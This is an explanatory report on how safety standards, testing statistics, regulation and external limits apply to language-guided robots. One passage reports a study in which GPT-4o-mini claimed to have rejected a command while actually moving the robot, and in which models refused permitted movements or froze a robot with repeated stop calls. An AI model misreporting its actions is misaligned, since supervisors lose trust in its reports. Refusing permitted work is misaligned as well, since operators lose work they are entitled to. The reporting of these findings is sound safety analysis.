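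Language models have since replaced much of the software behind those assistants, but a larger experiment with these models suggests that better answers do not remove the problem. In a 2025 preprint, Andrew Bean and co-authors at the University of Oxford reported giving nearly 1,300 people written medical scenarios. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group without them. The experiment used typed text and models from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current voice products, but it shows that people can still do poorly with a capable model.

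A music player needs a stricter standard once people use it for medical advice, even though the hardware is the same. Similarly, a humanoid robot that sorts metal brackets could use the same hands to sort pills. Mercedes-Benz may be satisfied with the 96% success rate reported for its bracket-sorting robots, because a worker can move a misplaced bracket. A care home could not accept that rate for pills unless someone checked every one.

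Ordinary chores can be dangerous too. Rachman and colleagues open with an imagined care-home resident in 2036 who asks a humanoid robot for a "nice and toasty" bath. Water at 60°C can cause a severe burn in about five seconds, so misinterpreting "toasty" could do far more harm than playing the wrong music when someone asks for jazz.

European rules also depend on an AI system's purpose, but the provider declares that purpose. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant only for convenience, automation or user assistance do not count, so the strictest rules do not apply to a robot's music player. They could also fail to cover software sold for convenience that an owner comes to rely on for her medication, because the provider, not the owner,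 decides its intended purpose.

### How safety engineers set a target

Engineers who design dangerous machines look for each way the machine could hurt someone, decide how much risk is tolerable, and add safety functions, such as an emergency stop, to keep the risk below that level. They then limit how often each safety function may fail dangerously, meaning that it fails to protect someone when it should. They set these limits instead of trying to make every part of the machine nearly perfect.

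Two standards define most of these limits. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4). ISO 13849, which covers machine control systems, has five performance levels (a to e), listed in Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*. The table matches the two sets of levels by dangerous failures per hour, for functions that operate often or continuously. The last column converts the upper limit of each band into years of continuous operation.

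| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 | At most one failure on average every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | a | 1.1 years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | b | 11 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | c | 38 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | d | 114 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | e | 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | None | 11,400 years |

Industrial machinery typically reaches level d and sometimes e, according to the chip maker Texas Instruments (2022). The levels refer to average rates of dangerous failure across many machines. If 10,000 robots ran continuously, each with a stop function at the highest failure rate that level d allows, about 88 of those functions would fail dangerously every year.

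The risk graph in ISO 13849 sets the level according to whether an injury could be serious and permanent, whether someone is often or continuously near the hazard, and whether they have little chance of avoiding it. All three are true for a robot that lifts frail patients all day, so the function that prevents a dangerous lift needs level e. A weak arm that could at worst bruise an alert adult, who seldom comes near it and can step away, needs only level a.

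A function that people rarely need has a limit per demand instead. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, puts the dividing line at one demand a year. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that engineers derive this limit from how often the function is needed and how often the accident would be tolerable:

allowed failures per demand = tolerable accidents per year / demands per year

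Suppose a robot needs its backup brake once every two years, and its makers would tolerate one accident from brake failure every 1,000 years. The brake can then fail on at most 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.2% of demands, which corresponds to SIL 2. A robot working among people needs to stop far more often than once a year, so its stop function is normally subject to the limits on failures per hour instead.

The limit applies to the whole chain from sensor to motor. Engineers add up the failure rates of its parts, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* describes. If a person-detecting sensor contributes 3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the safety computer 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the brakes 4 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 9 × 10⁻⁷, just inside level d. A sensor with a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would put the total in level c, even though that sensor would meet level d on its own.

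According to Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines*, a performance level requires other measures besides a low failure rate, including a suitable control system structure and the ability to detect faults. Proving that a finished robot meets its target can also take a very large amount of testing.

### Why a 95% success rate has no safety level

A robot's success rate is the share of tasks it completes, whereas a safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often one protective function fails per hour. A 95% success rate, or one failure in 20 tasks, therefore does not show whether the robot's protective functions meet SIL 1.

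Two robots can each succeed in 95% of their errands and still differ in how safe they are. One fails by coming back empty-handed, and a separate stop function at level d keeps it from hitting anyone. The other sometimes strikes someone's arm on the way, but the test still counts the errand as a success if the pill box arrives.

More accurate speech recognition or better grasping would raise both success rates without making either stop function more reliable. Conversely, a robot that never moves has a success rate of zero but does not injure anyone by moving.

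Error rates can be compared with safety limits if a language model takes over a safety function. Suppose saying "stop" is the only way to halt a robot, a nurse needs to say it once an hour, and the recogniser misses it 1% of the time. The robot then fails to stop 0.01 times per hour, which is 1,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. A 1% miss rate is optimistic, since recognisers make many more errors on very short phrases than on full sentences.

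Neural networks do not fit these calculations well. Hardware parts wear out or break at random, and engineers can estimate their hourly failure rates from records of similar parts. A vision network that fails to recognise a person lying on the floor has a design fault, and it may miss everyone in that position on every robot that runs the same software. IEC 61508 treats such faults separately and relies on careful development and checking to prevent them, not on an estimated failure rate.

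### Which standards apply to which robot

No single standard covers every language-guided robot. The table gives the main ones and their latest known status.

| Robot | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | ISO 10218 | New edition published in February 2025 |
| Service robot in a home or public building | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a second edition in final approval in June 2026 |
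| Humanoid in a factory | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| Surgical robot | IEC 80601-2-77 | Published in 2019 |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has clearer requirements for safety functions, new requirements for cybersecurity, and rules for robots that share a workspace with people. But its first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, excludes healthcare robots, consumer robots and robots used to lift people. Its chapters cover topics such as emergency stops and speed monitoring, and none of its headings concerns whether a robot correctly understands a spoken instruction.

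The draft second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial service robots but not medical ones. A robot that fetches a resident's slippers would come under this standard, but it would need to meet medical-device rules if its maker intended it to treat patients.

Existing robot standards suit humanoids poorly. The engineering association IEEE (2025) notes that most of them assume a machine that is fixed in place or stands stably without power. Cutting the power is the usual way to make a dangerous machine safe, but it can make a humanoid fall, possibly onto the person it was about to hit. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also finds that safety standards lag behind the technology.

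The standard meant to close this gap, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that must balance actively, however many legs they have. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's report on the ISO humanoid standard (2026). But the standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Even after 2028, a humanoid in a kitchen would have to rely on the service-robot standard, and one that lifts hospital patients would also have to meet medical-device rules if lifting counted as a medical purpose.

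Before a surgical robot can be sold, an independent body has to certify it as a medical device in the European Union, and the Food and Drug Administration has to clear or approve it in the United States. However, most surgical robots now in hospitals follow the movements of a surgeon's hands, so their approval is not evidence that a robot could safely carry out the same operation from spoken instructions.

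### New European rules and their delays

The new Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), there is no transition period, and any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function will need certification by an independent body. This summary may be too broad, because the categories it describes refer to "self-evolving behaviour", and makers could argue that a network that stops learning before sale does not evolve.

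The regulation does not apply to machines built for research and used temporarily in laboratories, which probably include many of the robots in published robustness tests. It also excludes certain electrical household appliances, but it is unclear from the wording whether a humanoid that does chores is one of them.

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties such as risk management and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, but these duties have been delayed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* (2026) confirms that the second date includes medical devices, which had been due to comply in August 2027. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards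 are not ready. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 removed machines from the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Machinery was the only one of twelve product sectors treated this way, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*.

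Critics object that this leaves workers without AI-specific protection in the meantime. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows why the system failed. The concern is reasonable, but the gap is smaller than it may sound. EUROGIP notes that the general safety requirements for machines still apply in full, and makers may use the AI Act's standards where these exist. Medical devices also have until August 2028. Whether the new arrangement is weaker depends on what the Commission writes and whether it finishes on time.

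An American product-liability lawyer, writing on Mondaq, argues that no coherent federal or state framework governs humanoids in American homes, although 1X Technologies already sells its NEO robot for $20,000. If such a robot misread a command, courts would have to decide who was responsible, considering parties such as the robot's maker, the developer of its AI model and the owner who worded the command ambiguously.

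China introduced a national system of standards for humanoid robots in early 2026 that covers safety and ethics, according to Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI*. In December it also proposed a mandatory ethics standard. According to Global Times, that standard deals mainly with privacy, accountability and emotional dependence, so it would do little to ensure that a robot fetches the right medicine.

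### Google's own restriction

Google's terms for its robot planner are stricter than most of these rules. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 bans the use of the company's robotics models for safety-critical work. The ban covers healthcare, transportation and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Users must also exercise discretion before using the models in production, commercial or public settings.

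That wording rules out using ER 2 to bring medication to hospital patients, and probably to patients at home too. The restriction is consistent with the test results, since a planner that breaks about 2% of safety instructions is unsuitable as the only safeguard on a ward. But the restriction is a condition of use, and the model card describes no technical barrier that would stop a hospital robot from sending the planner a request. The restriction also shifts some responsibility to the developer, who may know much less than Google about when the planner fails.

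### When an unreliable robot is better than none

A strict standard can cost lives if it keeps a useful robot away from people who have no better help. Suppose someone is trapped in a collapsed building that rescuers cannot enter, with a 20% chance of surviving until they clear a way in. A robot has a 50% chance of reaching her with water and a radio, which would raise her chance of survival to 80%. It also has a 5% chance of dislodging the rubble and killing her. In the remaining 45% of cases it gets stuck and changes nothing. Her overall chance of survival with the robot is

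0.50 × 80% + 0.45 × 20% + 0.05 × 0% = 49%

That is more than twice her chance without it. But no hospital would accept a robot that killed one in 20 patients while delivering water, because a nurse can do that with almost no risk.

Human help, where it exists, is also imperfect. In 2013, Richard Keers and co-authors reviewed 91 studies in which observers watched staff give medication. The median error rate was 8.0%, excluding timing errors. A robot that made mistakes with 4% of doses would not necessarily be safer than a nurse, because the harm depends on the kind of mistake. Many human errors are small departures from the correct procedure, and a robot that brought another patient's tablets in 4% of cases could do far more harm.

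Research on self-driving cars supports the case against waiting for near-perfection. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled the effects of allowing such cars on American roads at different dates. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. These results are projections for cars that are already safer than people, and no published test shows that a language-guided robot is safer than a carer at lifting patients or giving them medicine.

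The argument for accepting a less reliable robot is strongest when the alternative is no help at all, the person in danger is also the one who could benefit, and a failed attempt leaves that person no worse off. A collapsed building can meet all three conditions. A care home with exhausted staff is harder to judge, because its managers could hire more people. If they compare the robot only with an overworked nurse at the end of a double shift, the staff shortage lowers the standard the robot has to meet.

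A robot can also reduce the help patients already receive, because a nurse who trusts its reports may stop checking on them herself. Robots running the same software may fail together. A faulty update could cause the same mistake in every care home at the same time, whereas a tired nurse's mistakes are limited to her own work.

A robot that often fails at its task can usually still have a reliable stop function. A rescue robot that often gets stuck in the rubble may still be worth sending, but one that keeps pushing after its operator tells it to stop could bring the rubble down. The same distinction applies in a care home. Rachman and colleagues imagine a future in which robots carry laundry and restock cupboards, giving staff more time for residents. A robot that drops one towel in 20 could still make medication safer if it gave a nurse time to check each dose.

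## How much testing would prove a robot reliable enough

If a care home tested a medicine-carrying robot on 50 deliveries, a robot that fails on average once in every 50 would have about a 36% chance of making no mistakes, which might falsely reassure the staff. Ruling out rarer failures takes much more testing, and for the failure rates in safety standards, it soon takes more than most companies could manage.

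### Counting trials without a failure

Let p be the robot's chance of failing in any one trial. If the trials are independent, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly ask for 95% confidence, which means enough successes that a robot with failure rate p would have had only a 5% chance of producing them. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes 2,995. For a small failure rate p, the number of trials needed is about 3/p, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If the robot fails once during testing, the 1% threshold requires 473 trials instead of 299.

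A robot that meets the 1% limit can still fail this test. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of 299 straight successes. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a failure rate of about one in 5,800, nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

### Eight gallbladders

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a surgical robot working from instructions in ordinary language succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in the test. The gallbladders were outside the body, and none had been used in training.

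The robot has a planner that directs a second network, which controls movement. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article about the research, the planner processes recent images from the endoscope (a thin camera for looking inside the body) every three seconds. It then writes an instruction for the next step, such as "grab gallbladder", and, if something has gone wrong, a correction such as "move right arm to the right". The second network receives either the instruction or the correction and computes about two seconds of movement for a da Vinci, a robot that surgeons normally operate by hand.

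The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), reports about 18,000 training demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders. That is consistent with *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of the same procedure, although the article reports closer to 16,000. In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately put the robot in a failed state, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover, so the training covered some situations that ordinary recordings leave out.

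This seems to have helped. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure. In one case the clip applier moved to clip two tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to one. People only loaded clips and changed tools. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon but moved more smoothly.

Eight successes in eight trials still leave a wide range of possible failure rates. The highest rate compatible with them at 95% confidence is

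1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31%

Counting steps instead of operations doesn't give a tighter bound. Each operation had 17 steps, so the robot completed 136 in all, which rules out a failure rate above about 2.2% per step if the steps are independent. But a 2.2% chance of failure at each of 17 steps gives a 31% chance of failing the operation, the same figure as before.

The result does rule out a very unreliable robot, since one that failed half the time would have had a 0.4% chance of eight straight successes. It is also good evidence that a planner giving instructions in words can help a robot recover from its own small errors over a long task. It is much weaker evidence about surgery on a patient, because the test covered only the clipping and cutting stage, with no breathing to move the tissue and no real bleeding. The robot did also cope with red dye that imitated blood. Axel Krieger, one of the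 researchers, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could take over. A hospital would then need the failure rate of the robot and surgeon together, which these eight trials did not measure.

In a later experiment, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on recordings of a surgeon's hand-held instruments and had it remove the appendix from live rabbits. A surgeon used keypresses, not spoken instructions, to tell the robot which phase of the operation came next. The robot completed three of four operations.

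In the fourth trial, a controller stopped an arm before the learned policy had moved anything. Yee and colleagues attribute the failure to the controller, which is fair when judging the policy alone, but a patient would care about the whole system, which failed once in four trials. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 75%.

### From trials to hours

Safety standards limit the dangerous failures of a stop function per hour, so testers need to count hours too. If such failures occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives

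T ≈ 3/λ

For a limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours, the required test time T is about 3 million hours. One robot would have to run continuously for about 340 years to reach that total, while 1,000 robots running at the same time would take about four months.

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before roboticists. In 1993, Butler and Finelli considered flight software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). Such software would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Waiting for one failure would take 1.1 million years on a single test computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers.

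Their model of failure also suits neural networks. A design fault causes a failure only when a particular input arrives, and the failures look random because the inputs arrive at random. If a certain mixture of steam, lamplight and clutter makes a VLA miss the pill box, the VLA will probably miss it whenever those conditions recur.

Fixing each fault as it appears improves the software but does little to reduce the testing needed to prove it reliable. Butler and Finelli used data from one program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows because engineers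 find and remove the frequent faults first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. They found that clear statistical evidence of safety would take hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The lower end follows from the formula above. Roughly 1.1 people die in crashes per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so ruling out a higher rate takes about 270 million miles without a death. Showing that a car is slightly safer than a human driver takes far more miles, because testers must measure a small difference between two low death rates.

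More frequent events are easier to measure. In an email discussion of the RAND figures, Peter Bishop pointed out that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. Robot makers could similarly count dropped objects and light collisions instead of injuries. But a robot that rarely bumps into people may still injure someone when it misunderstands an instruction, so counting bumps would not be enough to estimate the injury rate.

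### What the formulas assume

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, that the robot doesn't change, and that test conditions match the conditions of use. Unfamiliar situations and software updates undermine all three assumptions.

Take 300 successful deliveries made up of ten in each of 30 kitchens. If one kitchen has an unfamiliar counter that confuses the robot, several of its ten trials may fail together, so ten trials there are worth less than ten in different kitchens. A common correction is

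effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number in each kitchen, and r measures how alike results within a kitchen are, from 0 to 1. With r at 0.5, the 300 trials give about as much information as 55 independent ones, which is enough to rule out failure rates above about 5%, rather than above 1%. Updates also make results more alike across a fleet, because a new fault reaches every robot at once.

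An update also changes the robot under test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the possible damage from a bad repair has no upper limit. They think the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure. Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5 about 15 weeks after version 2. Collecting 3 million hours on version 2 in that time would have required about 1,200 robots running day and night.

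If an update leaves a part untouched, such as the circuit that cuts motor power, engineers can reuse some of the old evidence about that part. This is harder with a neural network, because retraining can change its response to any input.

For a home robot, the hardest requirement is probably making the tests match the conditions of use. Suppose tests in familiar kitchens show a failure rate below 0.1%, but 1% of real errands involve something unfamiliar, and the robot fails in 30% of those. Those failures alone add 0.3 percentage points to the overall failure rate, three times the limit the tests seemed to prove.

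This happened in Yee and colleagues' experiment. They had built a program to recognise the phase of the operation from video. With the endoscope used on the test animals, it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon chose the phases. The procedure was the same, but the images differed enough to make the program too inaccurate to use.

### How well simulators predict real robots

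Computers can run thousands of simulated trials at once, which would solve the shortage of trials if simulated robots failed as often as real ones and for the same reasons. Several recent studies have compared simulated and real results, usually by correlation. Depending on the kind of correlation, a value of 1 means either that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated scores or that the models rank in the same order in both.

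In some studies, policies' scores in simulation correlate strongly with their scores on real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a neural network that generates the images a robot would see after each movement. Eight policies' scores in this simulated world had a correlation of 0.989 with their scores on RoboArena, a ranking based on real robots. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 across three tasks.

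A broader comparison is less encouraging. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) matched nine tabletop tasks in three simulators with the same tasks on a real arm. It tested five VLAs in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials, with four kinds of change. The table gives the correlation between the models' simulated and real rankings.

| Simulator | Blur and lighting | Moved objects | Reworded instructions | New objects | Average |
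|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the models matched the real-world ranking exactly for reworded instructions but was unrelated to it for blur and lighting. With only five models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so these figures are coarse. The real-world ranking is also uncertain, because each model had only five real trials for each combination of task and type of change.

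Training the models briefly in REALM before testing them there raised the simulator's average correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator became worse than before at showing which changes harmed the models most, probably because the models had adapted too closely to it.

A simulated failure rate can be wrong even when simulated and real scores correlate perfectly. If every simulated score were five points too high, the models would still be ranked correctly, but a robot that succeeded 99% of the time in simulation would succeed only 94% of the time in reality, failing six times as often as expected. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found a slight bias of this kind, despite strong correlations on four tasks.

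A simulator can also make a robot look less safe than it is. In Yee and colleagues' simulator, the chosen policy pushed an instrument dangerously far from its entry point in 19% of trials, but it never did so in 15 sessions with a real robot and a rabbit cadaver. The simulator still worked well for its purpose, which was to choose among 31 designs. The usual shortcut, comparing each design's predictions with recorded movements, would have misled the researchers, because some of the designs with the smallest prediction errors were the least safe.

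*PolaRiS* (2025) presents another simulator whose scores track RoboArena closely, but warns that the simulator does not entirely replace real tests. The paper also tried an openly available video model as a simulator and found that it often invented events when the robot touched an object. That is a serious fault for safety testing because a robot is most likely to hurt someone during contact.

For rare failures, it helps to split the real rate in two:

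real failure rate = rate of failures the simulator can reproduce + rate of failures it cannot

Ten million clean simulated trials reduce uncertainty about the first term if the simulator models those failures accurately. They provide no evidence about problems nobody put into the simulator, such as a sticky drawer or a frayed cable. Someone also has to check whether each trial succeeded, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

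### Getting more from each test

Testers can save time by staging dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. Suppose that in one errand out of 10,000, a child reaches for the kettle while the robot is lifting it. If the robot handles 299 staged versions without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time in that situation, and so that the situation causes fewer than one failure per million errands. Reaching the same conclusion from ordinary errands would take about three million of them without such a failure. The shortcut works only if testers know how often the situation occurs and stage it realistically, and it covers only the dangers they have listed.

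A robot with a narrow job, such as carrying sealed boxes along one corridor at night, will meet fewer surprises than one that cooks, and its tests can resemble its work much more closely. The test results stop applying when someone sends the robot elsewhere, so it also needs a reliable way to detect that it has left the permitted area.

Redundancy could reduce the number of tests further. Suppose a camera system and a pressure sensor can each stop the robot, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If their failures are independent, both fail once in a million times. Engineers could support that claim with about 6,000 tests of the separate parts. But if one failure in 100 affects both, for example through a shared power supply, both fail about 11 times in a million.

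Butler and Finelli object that experiments can't confirm independence at such low failure rates, because joint failures are too rare to count. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that combining separately designed programs is more reliable than using one, but the size of the gain is disputed. Two vision networks trained on similar pictures may well miss the same person. A camera and a pressure sensor have less in common, so it is more believable that they fail independently.

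Makers can also start with a few supervised robots and add more as the record grows. Ten robots working 2,000 hours each would log 20,000 hours in a year. If there were no dangerous failures, that would rule out a rate above about 1.5 dangerous failures per 10,000 hours, which is still 150 times too high for a limit of one per million hours.

Expanding too quickly can outrun the evidence. Suppose that before any testing, every failure rate seems equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours without one is then

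T / (T + t)

If the maker runs ten times as many robots for another year, t is ten times T and the chance is only 9%. The starting assumption is pessimistic, since engineers usually know something about a robot before they test it. Even so, a clean first year with ten robots is weak evidence that 100 robots will have a clean second year. The first users also take a risk that nobody has yet measured, so they need to know about it and agree to it.

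A safety case is a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine test results, analysis of the design and records from earlier versions, and a reviewer can challenge each step. This is more informative than a single success rate. But Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, though not enough to meet the most demanding targets. The safety standard IEC 61508 recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

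### What driverless taxis add

Driverless taxis are the best evidence that a machine with learned perception can build a large safety record among the public. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and co-authors from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. The taxis had significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries. Although the study is Waymo's own, outsiders can check much of the record using crash reports to American regulators.

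That distance was enough to compare injuries but well short of the 270 million miles needed for deaths, so the result agrees with Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic. It weakens their more pessimistic conclusion, that test driving is not a practical way to show safety, because a taxi company can keep collecting evidence while it carries paying passengers. Waymo used several of the methods above. It began with human safety drivers, confined the cars to mapped areas, tested heavily in simulation and gave the cars laser and radar sensors as well as cameras. It also updated the software along the way, so no single version drove all those miles, and the record reflects a series of programs and the company that maintains them.

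Such a record would be harder to build for a household robot. A taxi does one job, which can reasonably be measured in miles. A home robot may fold towels for an hour and then help someone out of a chair, and reliability at one task is little evidence of reliability at the other. Police and insurers record car crashes, so a robot taxi can be compared with human drivers, but nobody counts how often people drop a relative while helping them to bed.

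A taxi also avoids touching people and can usually stop at the roadside when something goes wrong. A hospital robot that lifts patients has to touch them, and it may leave a patient hanging if it stops halfway between the bed and the chair.

Accumulating enough test hours may soon be less of an obstacle. If a tenth of the 40,000 humanoids that China made in the first half of 2026 worked eight hours a day in homes, they would collect 3 million hours in about three months. Those hours would count toward a single safety claim only if the robots ran the same software and did comparable work, and someone recorded every injury.

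## Precautions for robots that work near people

Few makers can run enough tests to show that a planner or VLA fails as rarely as safety standards require. Engineers can instead assume the model will sometimes be wrong and limit the harm a wrong command can do. They put those limits in separate, simpler parts that the model cannot override, so only those parts have to meet the standard.

### Limits outside the model

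Suppose a VLA swings the arm toward the pill box while someone is leaning over the counter. Several limits can reduce the harm without correcting the VLA's mistake:

- A speed limit in the motor drives caps the arm's speed, whatever the VLA requests. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms carries 2.5 joules of energy at 1 metre per second but only about 0.16 joules at a quarter of that speed.
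- A force limit makes the motors give way when the arm meets resistance, so it pushes someone less hard or does not trap her against the counter.
- A restricted zone keeps the robot away from places such as the stairs or the cooker. It needs a position sensor that works independently of the model.
- Safety-rated person sensing stops the robot when someone comes too close. A light curtain, for example, stops a machine when anything breaks a row of light beams. It doesn't have to recognise a person, so unusual clothes or postures cannot confuse it.
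- A physical stop button works without speech recognition, an app or a network connection.

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, describes four ways of working together: a monitored stop, hand guiding, keeping a protective distance, and limiting power and force (Association for Advancing Automation, *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*). Only the last allows a moving robot to touch a person. A robot that helps someone out of a chair therefore depends on its force limit, but a limit low enough to prevent every bruise might leave the robot too weak to hold the person.

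A planner could also receive these limits as written rules, but it may not follow them. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested four language models on five such rules for a humanoid. One rule limited the robot to 30% of its top speed when a person was within a metre, and another required it to stop when a person was within half a metre. Each model handled five sessions of 100 typed commands with simulated sensor readings. The researchers repeated the sessions with a shortened conversation history.

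| Model | Rule violations in 500 commands, full history | Rule violations in 500 commands, shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 156 | 51 |

In one case, a person stood 0.6 metres away and the operator asked for 50% speed. GPT-4o-mini wrote that it had rejected the command but moved the robot forward at 50%. A supervisor reading the replies would have thought the robot was standing still.

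The models also refused movements that the rules allowed. Claude often refused to move when it should have slowed down. In an early run, Gemini called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its reply, which left the robot unresponsive.

These are small models, some of them old, and newer planners follow rules better. But a short program can compare a distance with half a metre correctly every time. Bajrami and colleagues recommend using such programs for fixed limits and using the language model for judgements that are hard to reduce to numbers, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first. Their experiment did not test that kind of judgement. The program also depends on accurate sensor readings. In three of the 61 violations by the cloud-based models, the measured distance was acceptable but the true distance was not.

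VLAs need outside limits too, because a robot can complete its task unsafely, for example by hitting something while putting a coffee pot on the burner. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks recordings of simulated tasks for this kind of unsafe behavior. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that tabletop policies with success rates above 90% were unsafe in 18% to 28% of trials. The benchmark does not cover closeness to people, burns or actual spills, so the share of unsafe trials could be higher in a kitchen with someone in it.

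A robot that stays within these limits and moves slowly and gently could still deliver the wrong tablets. Preventing this requires a different kind of barrier, such as a medicine drawer that opens only after a scanner has matched the patient's wristband to the prescription. Similarly, a valve that caps the temperature of bath water protects a resident even if the robot misinterprets a request for a "toasty" bath.

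### A learned halt and a safety-rated stop

Hansen and Xu report that Google's robot planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, stops a humanoid when someone is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Parada calls stopping when someone comes too close "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards".

That is correct, but the standards also limit how often the stop function may fail, and neither announcement gives a failure rate per hour. Google DeepMind has warned that such a halt is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. That warning was about Gemini Robotics 1.5 and predates ER 2, but the newer documents do not claim a safety rating either. Google's current developer guide, *Gemini Robotics ER*, makes users responsible for keeping the area around the robot safe. It also warns that the model can give wrong information, especially about inputs unlike its training data.

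The learned halt is still useful as an extra layer. It might detect a child running toward the kitchen before she reaches a light curtain, and slow the robot early. But engineers should choose the protective distance as if the learned halt did not exist. Siemens researchers took a similar approach in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), leaving their humanoid's laser-based obstacle stop out of the safety assessment because nobody had established how reliable it was.

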